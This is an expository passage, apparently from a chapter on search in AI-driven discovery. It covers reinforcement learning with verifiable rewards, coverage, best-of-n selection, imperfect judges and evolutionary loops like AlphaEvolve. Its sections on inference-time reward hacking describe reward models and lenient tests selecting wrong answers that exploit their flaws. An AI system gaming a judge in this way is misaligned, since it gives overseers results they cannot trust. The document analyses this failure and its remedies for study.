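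People had already done much of the selecting before the model saw any of this text. A mathematician whose first nine arguments fail usually publishes only the successful tenth, and programmers mostly share code that runs. The model therefore learns from many successes without seeing the failed attempts, which left no record, much like the gambler who sees only correct predictions. But people keep texts for many reasons besides accuracy, so the model also learns to produce rumours, bad advice and faulty programs.

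A later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, selects among the model's own attempts. As *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the model samples several answers to a problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then updates the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

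Suppose two answers out of eight are correct, so the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the size of the update for each answer depends on its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the others. Afterwards, the model is a little more likely to write answers like the two correct ones. If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

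This process has all three parts of Campbell's schema. The samples vary, the checking program selects among them, and the parameters retain the result. The circle search left the model unchanged, but here retention changes the generator, so its first answer to a new question already benefits from the many answers discarded during training. Kronfeldner's point about coupling also applies. If a later search uses the same kind of checker as the training did, that kind of checker has already helped to shape the answers it selects among.

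### New abilities or easier sampling?

Yue and colleagues started a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones easier to sample. They measured coverage, the probability that at least one of n answers is correct, because accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish these two possibilities. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

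Training can raise accuracy and lower coverage at the same time. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each on 5% of its attempts. Its accuracy is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it is almost certain to solve both. If after training it solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second, its accuracy rises to 30%, but it can solve only half the test, however many attempts it gets.

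Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell.

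With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

They also claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. They tested this partly by checking how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, but only for two problems. The claim also means little without a stated number of samples. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a trivial sense every proof is already present. If training raises the probability of a solution from one in a billion to one in ten, a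 search limited to 2,000 samples can find a solution it would almost certainly have missed before.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 with ProRL, which continued the training for much longer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that they found lasting gains in coverage on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but plateaus on others. It suggests that results often conflict because some base models already suit the task better than others.

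*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that, as in the example of eight wrong answers, a model learns nothing from the problems that most require new reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can get a model past this obstacle. Yue and colleagues had already found another way past it, called distillation, in which a model trains on long solutions written by a stronger model. Distillation raised the model's coverage at every number of attempts, with the new guidance coming from outside the model.

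Later results have complicated the picture. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports that trained models rated image quality better than their base models, however many samples each drew. Averaging a base model's ratings removed some of the noise but closed only part of the gap.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that could reconcile the two sides. They pretrained a small network to classify images, using data in which some classes were much more common than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Further training on the common classes reduced coverage. Training on the rare classes raised coverage at first, but later reduced it because the network was forgetting the common ones. They argue that, similarly, training a language model on hard problems extends its abilities the most, but long training on them erodes its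 performance on easy ones. If so, overall coverage shows only the balance of gains and losses, and a model may have learned something new even if its coverage fell.

Two studies from October 2026 examined what the gains consist of. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems. Under tight length limits, much of the improvement came from finishing answers within the limit. Where the starting models already had enough room, the trained models were mainly more reliable. To measure new abilities, Yang took each trained model's score on problems that its starting model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts, then subtracted the starting model's score on problems that the trained model had always answered wrongly. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on any test set. Of 144 physics problems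 that only the trained model had solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang sampled again or read the answers. However, all 20 starting models could already reason at length, so training may have had less to add.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model answer the problems again, inserting the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, but it raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

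These choices depended heavily on context. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers inserted the word according to a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. They also tried favouring outputs to which the base model already gave high probability, but this did not consistently improve results on AIME problems. So the trained model was doing more than giving the base model's most likely answers with higher probability.

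With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the two combined 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model was statistically clear, but its lead over the base model was less certain. Zhang and colleagues note that these results don't prove the trained model had found lines of reasoning that the base model lacked. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also suggests a shallow change, concluding that training altered the probabilities of a model's outputs without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors internally.

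The evidence so far favours Yue and colleagues on familiar mathematics, where most of the gain from training comes from making existing solutions easier to sample. The evidence that this holds generally is weaker, since training does seem to extend abilities on tasks where the base model performs poorly. Yue, Zhang and Yang tested language models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the balance between these two effects could be different in much larger ones.

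### What a hint adds

A prompt can give the generator further knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on the 26-circle problem three times with its expert prompt and three times with a prompt that contained little beyond the task. The expert prompt gave the best known sum as 2.635, suggested placing circles at corners and edges, and recommended a software package for optimising the radii. All three runs with the expert prompt reached the known bound, compared with one of the three without it.

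Six runs are too few to be sure that the hints made the difference. If the prompt had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, there would be a one-in-five chance that three of the successes were in the expert group.

The same hints made two simpler methods worse. The best sum from independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the best from the simple search in rounds fell from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that somebody wrote the prompt after watching ShinkaEvolve's mistakes. A warning about one kind of mistake does little for a method that rarely makes it, and may distract from the mistakes it does make. But when the researchers supplied a function that computes the largest possible radii for any given set of centres, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's result with 1,000 programs.

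A hint can also help without describing a method. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. One of their problems was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible. The problem is set in a plane of q² points, whose coordinates come from a finite number system with q elements. A set of these points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

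When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out roughly q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q points. For q = 10,201 (101²), these expressions are about 1.03 million and 94,000, ignoring constant factors. When the researchers reran the experiment and told the system that the better size was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed multiple of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known size in several different ways.

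The researchers had told the language model how good a solution could be, but not how to build one. The formula itself may have been a clue, because q^(3/2) is a whole number only when q is a perfect square, which suggests constructions that use the square root of q. The hint could also have made the model more likely to draw on published work from its training data. Either way, the hint contained the result of a search that mathematicians had already carried out.

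Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They add that it would use a piece of advice as fully as it could while keeping to the gist of it. This helps when the advice is good, but bad advice could confine the whole search. The researchers sometimes got better results by providing less information. When they wanted a general formula, they showed the system its best solutions only for small cases, which seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

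### Withholding the task

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, tested whether a generator does better when it is given less information. They used five language models and 12 scientific tasks, including planning spacecraft trajectories, detecting anomalies in data and forecasting brain activity. Each model first proposed an idea, along with a published paper to support it, and then wrote a program to carry the idea out. In one condition, the model was given the full task description from the start. In the other, it was given only a limited summary until it had proposed its idea, and then the full description for writing the program. Each model produced 112 proposals per task in each condition.

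The researchers scored the proposals with a version of Simonton's creativity formula. Utility was the program's measured improvement over a baseline, divided by the best improvement any proposal achieved on that task. A language model judged non-obviousness by estimating how strongly existing knowledge would have led someone to expect the idea to work. The creativity and utility figures are averages for the top 1% of proposals, about one in each batch of 112, and the other two figures are averages over all proposals.

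| Measure | Full description | Limited summary |
|---|---|---|
| Top creativity | 0.462 ± 0.045 | 0.530 ± 0.043 |
| Top utility | 0.524 ± 0.043 | 0.571 ± 0.041 |
| Mean originality | 0.926 ± 0.004 | 0.955 ± 0.002 |
| Mean non-obviousness | 0.609 ± 0.015 | 0.713 ± 0.012 |

The ± figures are standard errors, which indicate how much each average might vary by chance. The ranges overlap for creativity and utility, so these averages alone don't establish that withholding information made the ideas more creative or useful. Comparing the two conditions task by task might give a clearer answer. The rise in non-obviousness is more than five times the uncertainty in the difference, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

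Originality here measures how little the generator repeats an idea within a batch, not whether the idea is new to science. The researchers had a language model group proposals that expressed the same idea, and gave higher scores to ideas in smaller groups. In a batch of 112, an idea that appears once scores 1, and one that appears ten times scores about 0.51. An idea from a 50-year-old textbook would also score 1 if the generator proposed it only once.

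Ordinary ideas also worked nearly as well as surprising ones. A rival prompting method, "No-Domain", scored only 0.117 for top creativity, but its top utility of 0.530 was within the margin of error of the 0.571 for limited information. The creativity advantage of limited information therefore came mostly from its ideas being rarer and harder to predict, and much less from their working better.

Five researchers with PhD-level expertise checked the automatic judgements. They agreed with 84% of the pairs that the language model had grouped together and 73% of those it had separated, so some ideas that counted as different were probably the same. They also rated 150 successful proposals for non-obviousness on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each one. Proposals from the limited-information method averaged 3.64, compared with 2.97 for a method that asked for analogies.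 The ratings agreed moderately well with the automatic scores, which supports the scoring. They don't isolate the effect of withholding information, because the experts did not compare the limited and full versions of the same prompt.

Despite the paper's title, the variation was not blind in the biologists' sense. The models still had a summary of the task and everything they had learned in training, and they fitted each idea to the full description when they wrote the program. Limiting the models' information in this way weakens coupling but does not remove it.

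### When knowledge helps and when it anchors

Xu and colleagues argue that a full task description anchors a model to familiar approaches, because every sample responds to the same details. They also argue mathematically that more information can make the best proposal worse, but this argument applies only if the more useful ideas are less closely associated with those shared details.

Suppose a problem has two possible approaches, A and B, and only one can lead to a solution. A generator uses A in 20% of its samples and B in 80%. One in a thousand samples that use the right approach succeeds. A hint in favour of A changes the shares to 90% and 10%. If A is right, the hint raises the chance of finding a solution within 2,000 samples from 33% to 83%. If B is right, the hint lowers that chance from 80% to 18%. So the hint is worth giving only if A has at least about a 55% chance of being right.

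Knowledge is most likely to help when somebody has already found a good solution, as with the Nikodym sets, because the hint then contains the result of a successful search. It is more likely to anchor a generator to the usual methods when those methods have already failed. A description of a well-known open problem can have this effect even if it contains no recommended method, since a model has probably seen similar descriptions next to the standard approaches. Reinforcement learning involves a similar trade-off, because it concentrates a model's samples on what worked in training. This helps when a search is limited to a few attempts, but may hurt when it can make hundreds.

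Someone who doesn't know whether a hint is good can give it to only half the samples. In the example, this gives a 67% chance of success if A is right and a 59% chance if B is right, so a bad hint does far less damage. Mixing models can provide similar protection. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did worse with only the strongest language models than when it occasionally used cheaper ones, whose ideas were generally weaker but more varied.

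## Best-of-n: what selection can and cannot add

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest kind of search to analyse, because the generator never changes and each draw is independent of the others. Any improvement over a single draw must therefore come from the choice among candidates. An exact checker always selects a correct candidate if there is one, so success depends only on whether the n candidates include a correct one.

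### Waiting for a correct candidate

If each of n independent draws is correct with probability p, all n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as given earlier. With 1,000 draws, a solution that the generator produces once in 1,000 tries turns up 63% of the time, and one that it produces once in a million tries turns up 0.1% of the time.

When p is small, an even chance of success takes about 0.7/p draws, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. For the one-in-a-million solution, that means about 700,000 and 3 million draws, respectively. A generator ten times as likely to produce the solution needs a tenth as many. If p is zero, no number of draws will help.

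In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 answers to each problem in several problem sets and found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, kept rising as the number of answers grew. Bay and Yearick reanalysed their data in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). On competition mathematics, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27% of the time with a single answer, but at least one of its 10,000 answers was right for 98% of the problems.

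Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, measured coverage with a nearly exact checker. Their model writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They counted a proof only if Lean accepted it without gaps and it contained the original theorem word for word, so the model could not get credit for proving an easier statement. On 244 problems at the level of school competitions, coverage was 89.8% with 32 attempts per problem and 93.0% with 2,048. On 672 harder problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the same increase in attempts raised the number solved from 48 to 93. Only five of those 45 extra solutions came from doubling the attempts from 1,024 to 2,048.

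Returns can also shrink much sooner. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 very hard problems, whose answers are usually too complicated to guess. The model solved 85 problems (29%) in one run and 134 (46%) in at least one of the 32. Doubling the runs from one to two added 5.4 percentage points, while doubling them from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch AI then ran the model another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. Epoch AI estimated that the share of problems solved at least once would level off below 50%.

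That estimate goes beyond the data. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has an 88% chance of failing 132 times in a row. Epoch AI makes the same point with a ten-step problem. If the model has an even chance of getting each step right, it needs about 709 tries for an even chance of solving the problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that a test with n attempts per problem cannot establish coverage for more than n attempts without extra assumptions, however many problems it includes.

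A better generator can replace a lot of sampling. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of the problems in the benchmark's hardest tier in one run. GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting needed ten runs to solve as many.

The chance that a single attempt succeeds matters more as attempts become expensive. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved one problem in all six attempts, another in two out of four and a third in one out of three, counting both official attempts and some extra ones with larger budgets. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Few people would pay for thousands of these, but if each attempt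 has a one-in-three chance, three attempts give about a 70% chance of at least one success. These success rates cover only problems the model resolved at least once, so they overstate how often a typical attempt works.

### Draws that resemble one another

The coverage formula assumes that draws are independent. Suppose a language model chooses a plan and then writes 100 programs that follow it. One plan in ten is sound, and a program based on a sound plan works one time in ten. The other plans never produce a working program, so on average 1% of programs work. If each program had its own independently chosen plan, at least one of the 100 would work 63% of the time. If all 100 share one plan, the chance falls to 10%, about the same as with ten independent programs, because nine plans in ten are unsound.

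Bay and Yearick borrow a formula for this from survey research, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n_eff is the effective number of draws, and ρ is the correlation between one draw's success and another's. In the example, ρ is about 0.09, so 100 programs count as ten, and a million would count as only 11. Strictly, the formula measures how precisely the draws estimate the average success rate. Coverage depends on more than ρ, but correlation of this kind always lowers it.

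Separate answers to a single prompt are nearly independent. Bay and Yearick examined five sessions in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A problem's success rate barely changed between sessions, and the resulting correlation between answers to the same problem was 0.0007. Across the whole set, the correlation was about 0.4, almost entirely because some problems were harder than others.

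The coverage formula therefore works for a single problem but can be badly wrong when applied to an average success rate across problems. If a model solves one problem on 20% of its attempts and never solves another, its average success rate is 10%. Using that average, the formula predicts 88% coverage after 20 attempts, but true coverage is 49%. Differences in difficulty also explain why coverage of a benchmark rises so slowly. The model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, and the remaining problems have smaller and smaller values of p.

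Exact repeats add nothing. A thief who makes 10,000 random guesses at a four-digit code, with repeats allowed, has a 63% chance of finding it, whereas trying every code once is certain to work. Training can make a language model's answers more alike, which is a common explanation for the loss of coverage described earlier. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) points out that collections of worked solutions usually contain only one or a few per problem, so a model trained on them learns to reproduce those few.

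### How fast the best score grows

Many judges, like the circle-packing script, give a score instead of a verdict. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of their spread. The share of candidates more than t standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of n candidates should score near the level that one candidate in n exceeds. Setting e^(−t²/2) equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm, so the best score is about μ + σ√(2 ln n).

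This growth is very slow. The estimate is somewhat high for practical values of n. The exact averages are 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for the best of 100 candidates, 3.85 for the best of 10,000 and 4.86 for the best of a million. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million therefore raises the best one by about one standard deviation, and improving the average candidate by one standard deviation would raise it as much.

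Scores need not follow a bell curve. No packing of 26 circles can beat the true maximum, so extra draws can only bring the best score slowly closer to it. In other fields, a few candidates may be far better than the rest, and the best score can then grow as a power of n. A large search is much more worthwhile in that case, but a few hundred draws may not reveal which case applies.

### Choosing without a checker

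When no checker exists, a common substitute is to take the answer the model gives most often. In Bay and Yearick's data on 500 problems, a single answer was right about 27% of the time. With 256 answers per problem, at least one was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. Voting therefore missed an available correct answer for 43% of the problems, and it had almost stopped improving after 64 answers.

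Drawing more candidates makes a vote more stable, which helps only if the most common answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A large enough vote will almost certainly pick that wrong answer. It would pick the right one, still at 30%, if no single wrong answer appeared more than 5% of the time. Voting is a poor way to make discoveries because it favours whatever the generator already tends to produce.

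### Rare insights need strict judges

Judges that test each candidate also make mistakes. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is correct, and the judge accepts every correct candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Among a million candidates, it accepts all 100 correct ones and about 9,999 wrong ones, so only about 1% of the accepted candidates are correct.

Drawing more candidates doesn't change that proportion. A search that stops at the first acceptance will end after about 99 draws on average, long before a correct candidate is likely to appear. The search may still look productive to the person running it.

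The same judge would be quite useful on an easier problem. If one candidate in ten were correct, about 92% of those it accepted would be correct. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by 100 in both cases, which raises odds of 1 to 9 to about 11 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9,999 only to about 1 to 100. For half of the accepted candidates to be correct, the false acceptance rate must be about as low as p, which is one in 10,000 for the harder problem. For 99% of them to be correct, the rate must be about one in a million.

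A second judge with the same 1% error rate would raise the share of correct candidates to about half if the two judges made their mistakes independently, but they often don't. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine language models used as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for effective draws, the nine count as only about two independent judges. Even numerical checks in mathematics can be too lenient. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* that 50 of one model's answers matched the required number but broke the rules.

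Even a slightly lenient judge can inflate measured coverage and make extra sampling look much better than it is. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) sets 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science and has language models judge the proofs by majority vote. The judges accepted Claude Fable 5's proofs for 37 problems in one run, and for 62 in at least one of five runs. If they wrongly accepted 1% of bad proofs, these errors would add about 14 problems over the four extra runs, which is more than half of the increase. The judges' actual error rate may be lower.

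Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested the effect on programming tasks. They used the ordinary tests from the HumanEval benchmark as the judge and a much larger set of hidden tests as the independent standard. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers, but it failed the hidden tests.

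If a search samples programs until one passes the ordinary tests, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. This share was lower for weaker models, and some of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited samples.

The researchers also counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong but accepted one as a loss of 4. On this scale, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four models they analysed. With a large enough loss, it was best not to draw at all. Programs accepted later were less likely to be correct because the easy tasks had already produced a passing program within a few draws, leaving the hard tasks, where p is small. Stroebl and colleagues note that the tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. The limit follows from the arithmetic, though newer models and better tests would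 change these figures.

### The best correct candidate against the best wrong one

Requiring a higher score from a judge makes selection stricter, but this helps only if correct candidates are more common among the high scorers. The same condition applies to best-of-n, which raises the required score automatically by passing only the top candidate out of n.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) turns this into a theory. A search succeeds only if its best-scoring correct candidate outscores its best-scoring wrong one. Among n draws, about np candidates are correct and n(1 − p) are wrong, and each group has its own distribution of scores. When n is large, the upper ends, or tails, of the two distributions determine which group contains the highest-scoring candidate.

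With two draws, the judge matters only when one candidate is correct and the other is wrong. Going from one draw to two therefore raises accuracy if a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. This can be true even if the highest scores go to wrong candidates, so there are four possible patterns. The last column shows when each occurs if the scores of correct and wrong candidates each follow a bell curve.

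| From one draw to two | With very many draws | Overall pattern | Scores of correct candidates, compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises | Correct candidates win | Steady improvement | Higher average, equal or wider spread |
| Accuracy falls | Correct candidates win | Decline, then improvement | Lower average, wider spread |
| Accuracy rises | Wrong candidates win | Improvement, then decline | Higher average, narrower spread |
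| Accuracy falls | Wrong candidates win | Steady decline | Lower average, equal or narrower spread |

Improvement followed by decline is the treacherous pattern, because a small trial makes the judge look reliable. The growth formula for the best score gives an estimate of when the trouble starts. Write μ_c and σ_c for the average and spread of the correct candidates' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of the wrong ones. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score when

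μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the crossover:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Suppose correct candidates score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, but the wrong candidates' scores have a larger spread. If the spread is larger by 0.5, the best-scoring wrong candidate is expected to overtake the best-scoring correct one after about 7 draws. If it is larger by only 0.2, this takes about 270,000 draws. A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether selection starts to favor wrong candidates almost at once or not within any ordinary number of draws.

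The crossover is approximate, and it is not the number of draws that gives the highest accuracy. The formula leaves out p, even though wrong candidates have more chances at a high score when correct ones are rare. It is also unreliable for small n, and Yano and colleagues do not act on it before 32 draws. A calculated crossover of 7 therefore means only that the crossover comes after very few draws.

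In simulations with bell-shaped scores, accuracy peaked close to the predicted crossover. The researchers also used six reward models to score Brown's stored answers, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, as the treacherous pattern requires. This evidence is only suggestive, because the outcome depends on the few highest scores, where a bell curve fitted to all the data may be badly wrong.

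An imperfect judge slows progress even when correct candidates eventually win. With an exact checker, each equal-sized batch of extra draws cuts the chance of failure by the same factor. In Yano and colleagues' model with bell-shaped scores, the chance of error falls roughly as a power of the number of draws, so each halving of that chance takes many more draws than the one before.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

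Yu, Wu and Block (2026) observed the decline directly in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer questions from three tests, varied the number of answers per question from 1 to 512, and kept the answer to each question that the reward model OASST scored highest.

| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy with 512 draws |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
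| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

In one example of what the reward model favored, it ranked a long, neatly numbered, wrong answer first out of 1,000. The problem says that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. It asks for the difference between Raymond and David, which is 100 pounds. The top-ranked answer took half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and got 50.

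Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this kind of decline in 2022. They treated one reward model's scores as the true scores and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used the same method with 12,600 answers to each prompt, and in some runs deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. As n increased, the true score rose and then fell in some cases, and fell from the start in others.

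They compare the decline to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring candidate is likely to be one the judge overrated, and the largest overestimate tends to grow with the number of candidates.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, however the judge's score relates to the truth. This is too general. Suppose the only good candidates are those scoring between the 50th and 99th percentiles and those in the top 0.01%. The chance of selecting a good one rises from 49% with one draw to 90% with ten, falls to 10% with 1,000, and rises again to over 99% with 100,000. It is reasonable to expect a single peak when quality rises with the score and then falls, but in general accuracy may recover after it declines.

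### Three remedies and their costs

One remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), where r is the candidate's score, instead of always taking the top one. If λ is 0, every candidate has the same chance, and as λ increases the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With λ = 1, three candidates scoring 3, 2 and 0 have chances of about 71%, 26% and 3.5%.

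Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure chooses λ, or n in ordinary best-of-n. It needs a sample of candidates with both the judge's scores and true scores, and finds the setting at which true quality stops improving. In an artificial test where the judge was wrong only about its top 5% of answers, softened selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

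The main expense is obtaining the true scores, which must come from people or a costlier judge. A setting that suits one kind of problem may not suit another. Softening also makes the method more likely to miss a rare good candidate. If one candidate scores 3 points more than 9,999 equally mediocre ones, the method with λ = 1 picks it only 0.2% of the time.

Yu and colleagues' remedy is pessimistic scoring, which subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they use the size of its error as the penalty. The selector keeps the candidate with the highest r − λα, where r is the reward model's score, α is the penalty and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the laundry problem, the wrong answer dropped from first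 place to 996th.

With 512 draws, pessimistic scoring raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%. Most of this gain came from the penalty, since picking the most familiar-looking answer and ignoring the reward model's score gave 80.3%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, but adding the reward model's score lowered accuracy to 11.0%. Familiarity may have helped partly because the questions required a particular answer format, which typical answers followed and the laundry answer did not.

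Pessimistic scoring requires training another network and roughly doubles the work of scoring. A more serious problem for discovery is that it can penalise real insights, which are also likely to be unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method, which kept the selected answers close to the generator's usual output, for rejecting good answers that were slightly unusual. Their own method can also reject good unusual answers that the judge scored correctly.

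Yano and colleagues propose stopping early. As scores come in, their method fits two overlapping bell curves to them and treats the group with the higher average as correct. If the other group has the wider spread, the method estimates the crossover and stops once the search has passed it. The method doesn't need true scores, and stopping early reduces computation. With a reward model especially prone to the decline, it improved accuracy on the problems where accuracy declined. Stopping did not improve accuracy where it was still rising.

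The method depends on having correct answers among the early candidates. If only one candidate in 10,000 is correct, the first 32 include a correct one 0.3% of the time, so both groups almost certainly contain only wrong answers. The method also labels the two groups the wrong way round if wrong answers score higher on average.

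## Repeated rounds of search guided by a verifier

A search that works in rounds can keep a candidate that is only partly right and build on it, so that small gains add up, whereas best-of-n sampling gets no benefit from such a candidate. This process is called cumulative selection, and its best-known illustration comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*.

### A phrase of 28 characters

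Dawkins programmed a computer to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, and each could be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. A computer that generated a billion random strings per second would take about 4 × 10^23 years on average to produce the line.

Dawkins's program began with a random string, made copies of it with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the line, and then copied that one in turn. It reached the line in a few dozen rounds. A simpler version shows why this is fast. It picks one of the 28 positions at random, replaces its character with a random one, and undoes the change if it reduces the number of correct characters. When k characters are wrong, the chance that a change corrects one of them is (k/28) × (1/27), so the next improvement takes 756/k tries on average. Adding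 up these waits from k = 28 down to k = 1 gives about 3,000 tries.

The ten-step problem described earlier took about 709 complete attempts for an even chance of success. If a judge could check each step separately, the model could keep the correct steps. It would need two tries per step on average, so it would finish after about 20 single-step tries.

The phrase search works only because the judge already contains the answer, so the search can never discover anything. Dawkins acknowledged that evolution has no distant target of this kind. The judge also scores every correct character. If it accepted only the complete line, the search would have no partial successes to keep and would again have to search among all 10^40 strings. If it scored only complete words, finding "METHINKS" alone would take about 280 billion random tries.

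A useful search doesn't need a known target. The circle script, for example, can measure a packing without containing the best one. But the search does need a verifier that scores partial success, and the partial successes must lead towards a good solution. In the phrase example, every correct character is a step towards the answer. A packing, however, can reach a point where every small adjustment lowers the sum of the radii, even though a very different arrangement would have a higher sum. A search that accepts only small improvements will get stuck there.

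### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve applies cumulative selection to computer programs. Georgiev and colleagues and *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describe a loop with these steps:

1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is the code that scores programs. The starting program becomes the first member of the population, a database of programs and their scores.
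2. The system chooses a parent from the population, usually one with a high score.
3. It puts the parent's code into a prompt, along with a description of the problem and a request for improvements. A language model then rewrites some or all of the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores the result.
5. The system stores the new program if it is good enough, and returns to step 2.

The loop runs hundreds or thousands of times. Having a language model rewrite a program is a much more powerful way to vary it than changing a random character, because the model can replace the program's whole method at once. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models and needed millions of samples, whereas AlphaEvolve can work with thousands.

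If the top program were always the parent, near-copies of it would soon fill the population, so systems of this kind sometimes pick weaker programs too. CodeEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, often picks parents with probability proportional to 1 divided by their rank (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, *CODEEVOLVE*, 2025). With four programs, the best has a 48% chance of being picked and the worst has a 12% chance.

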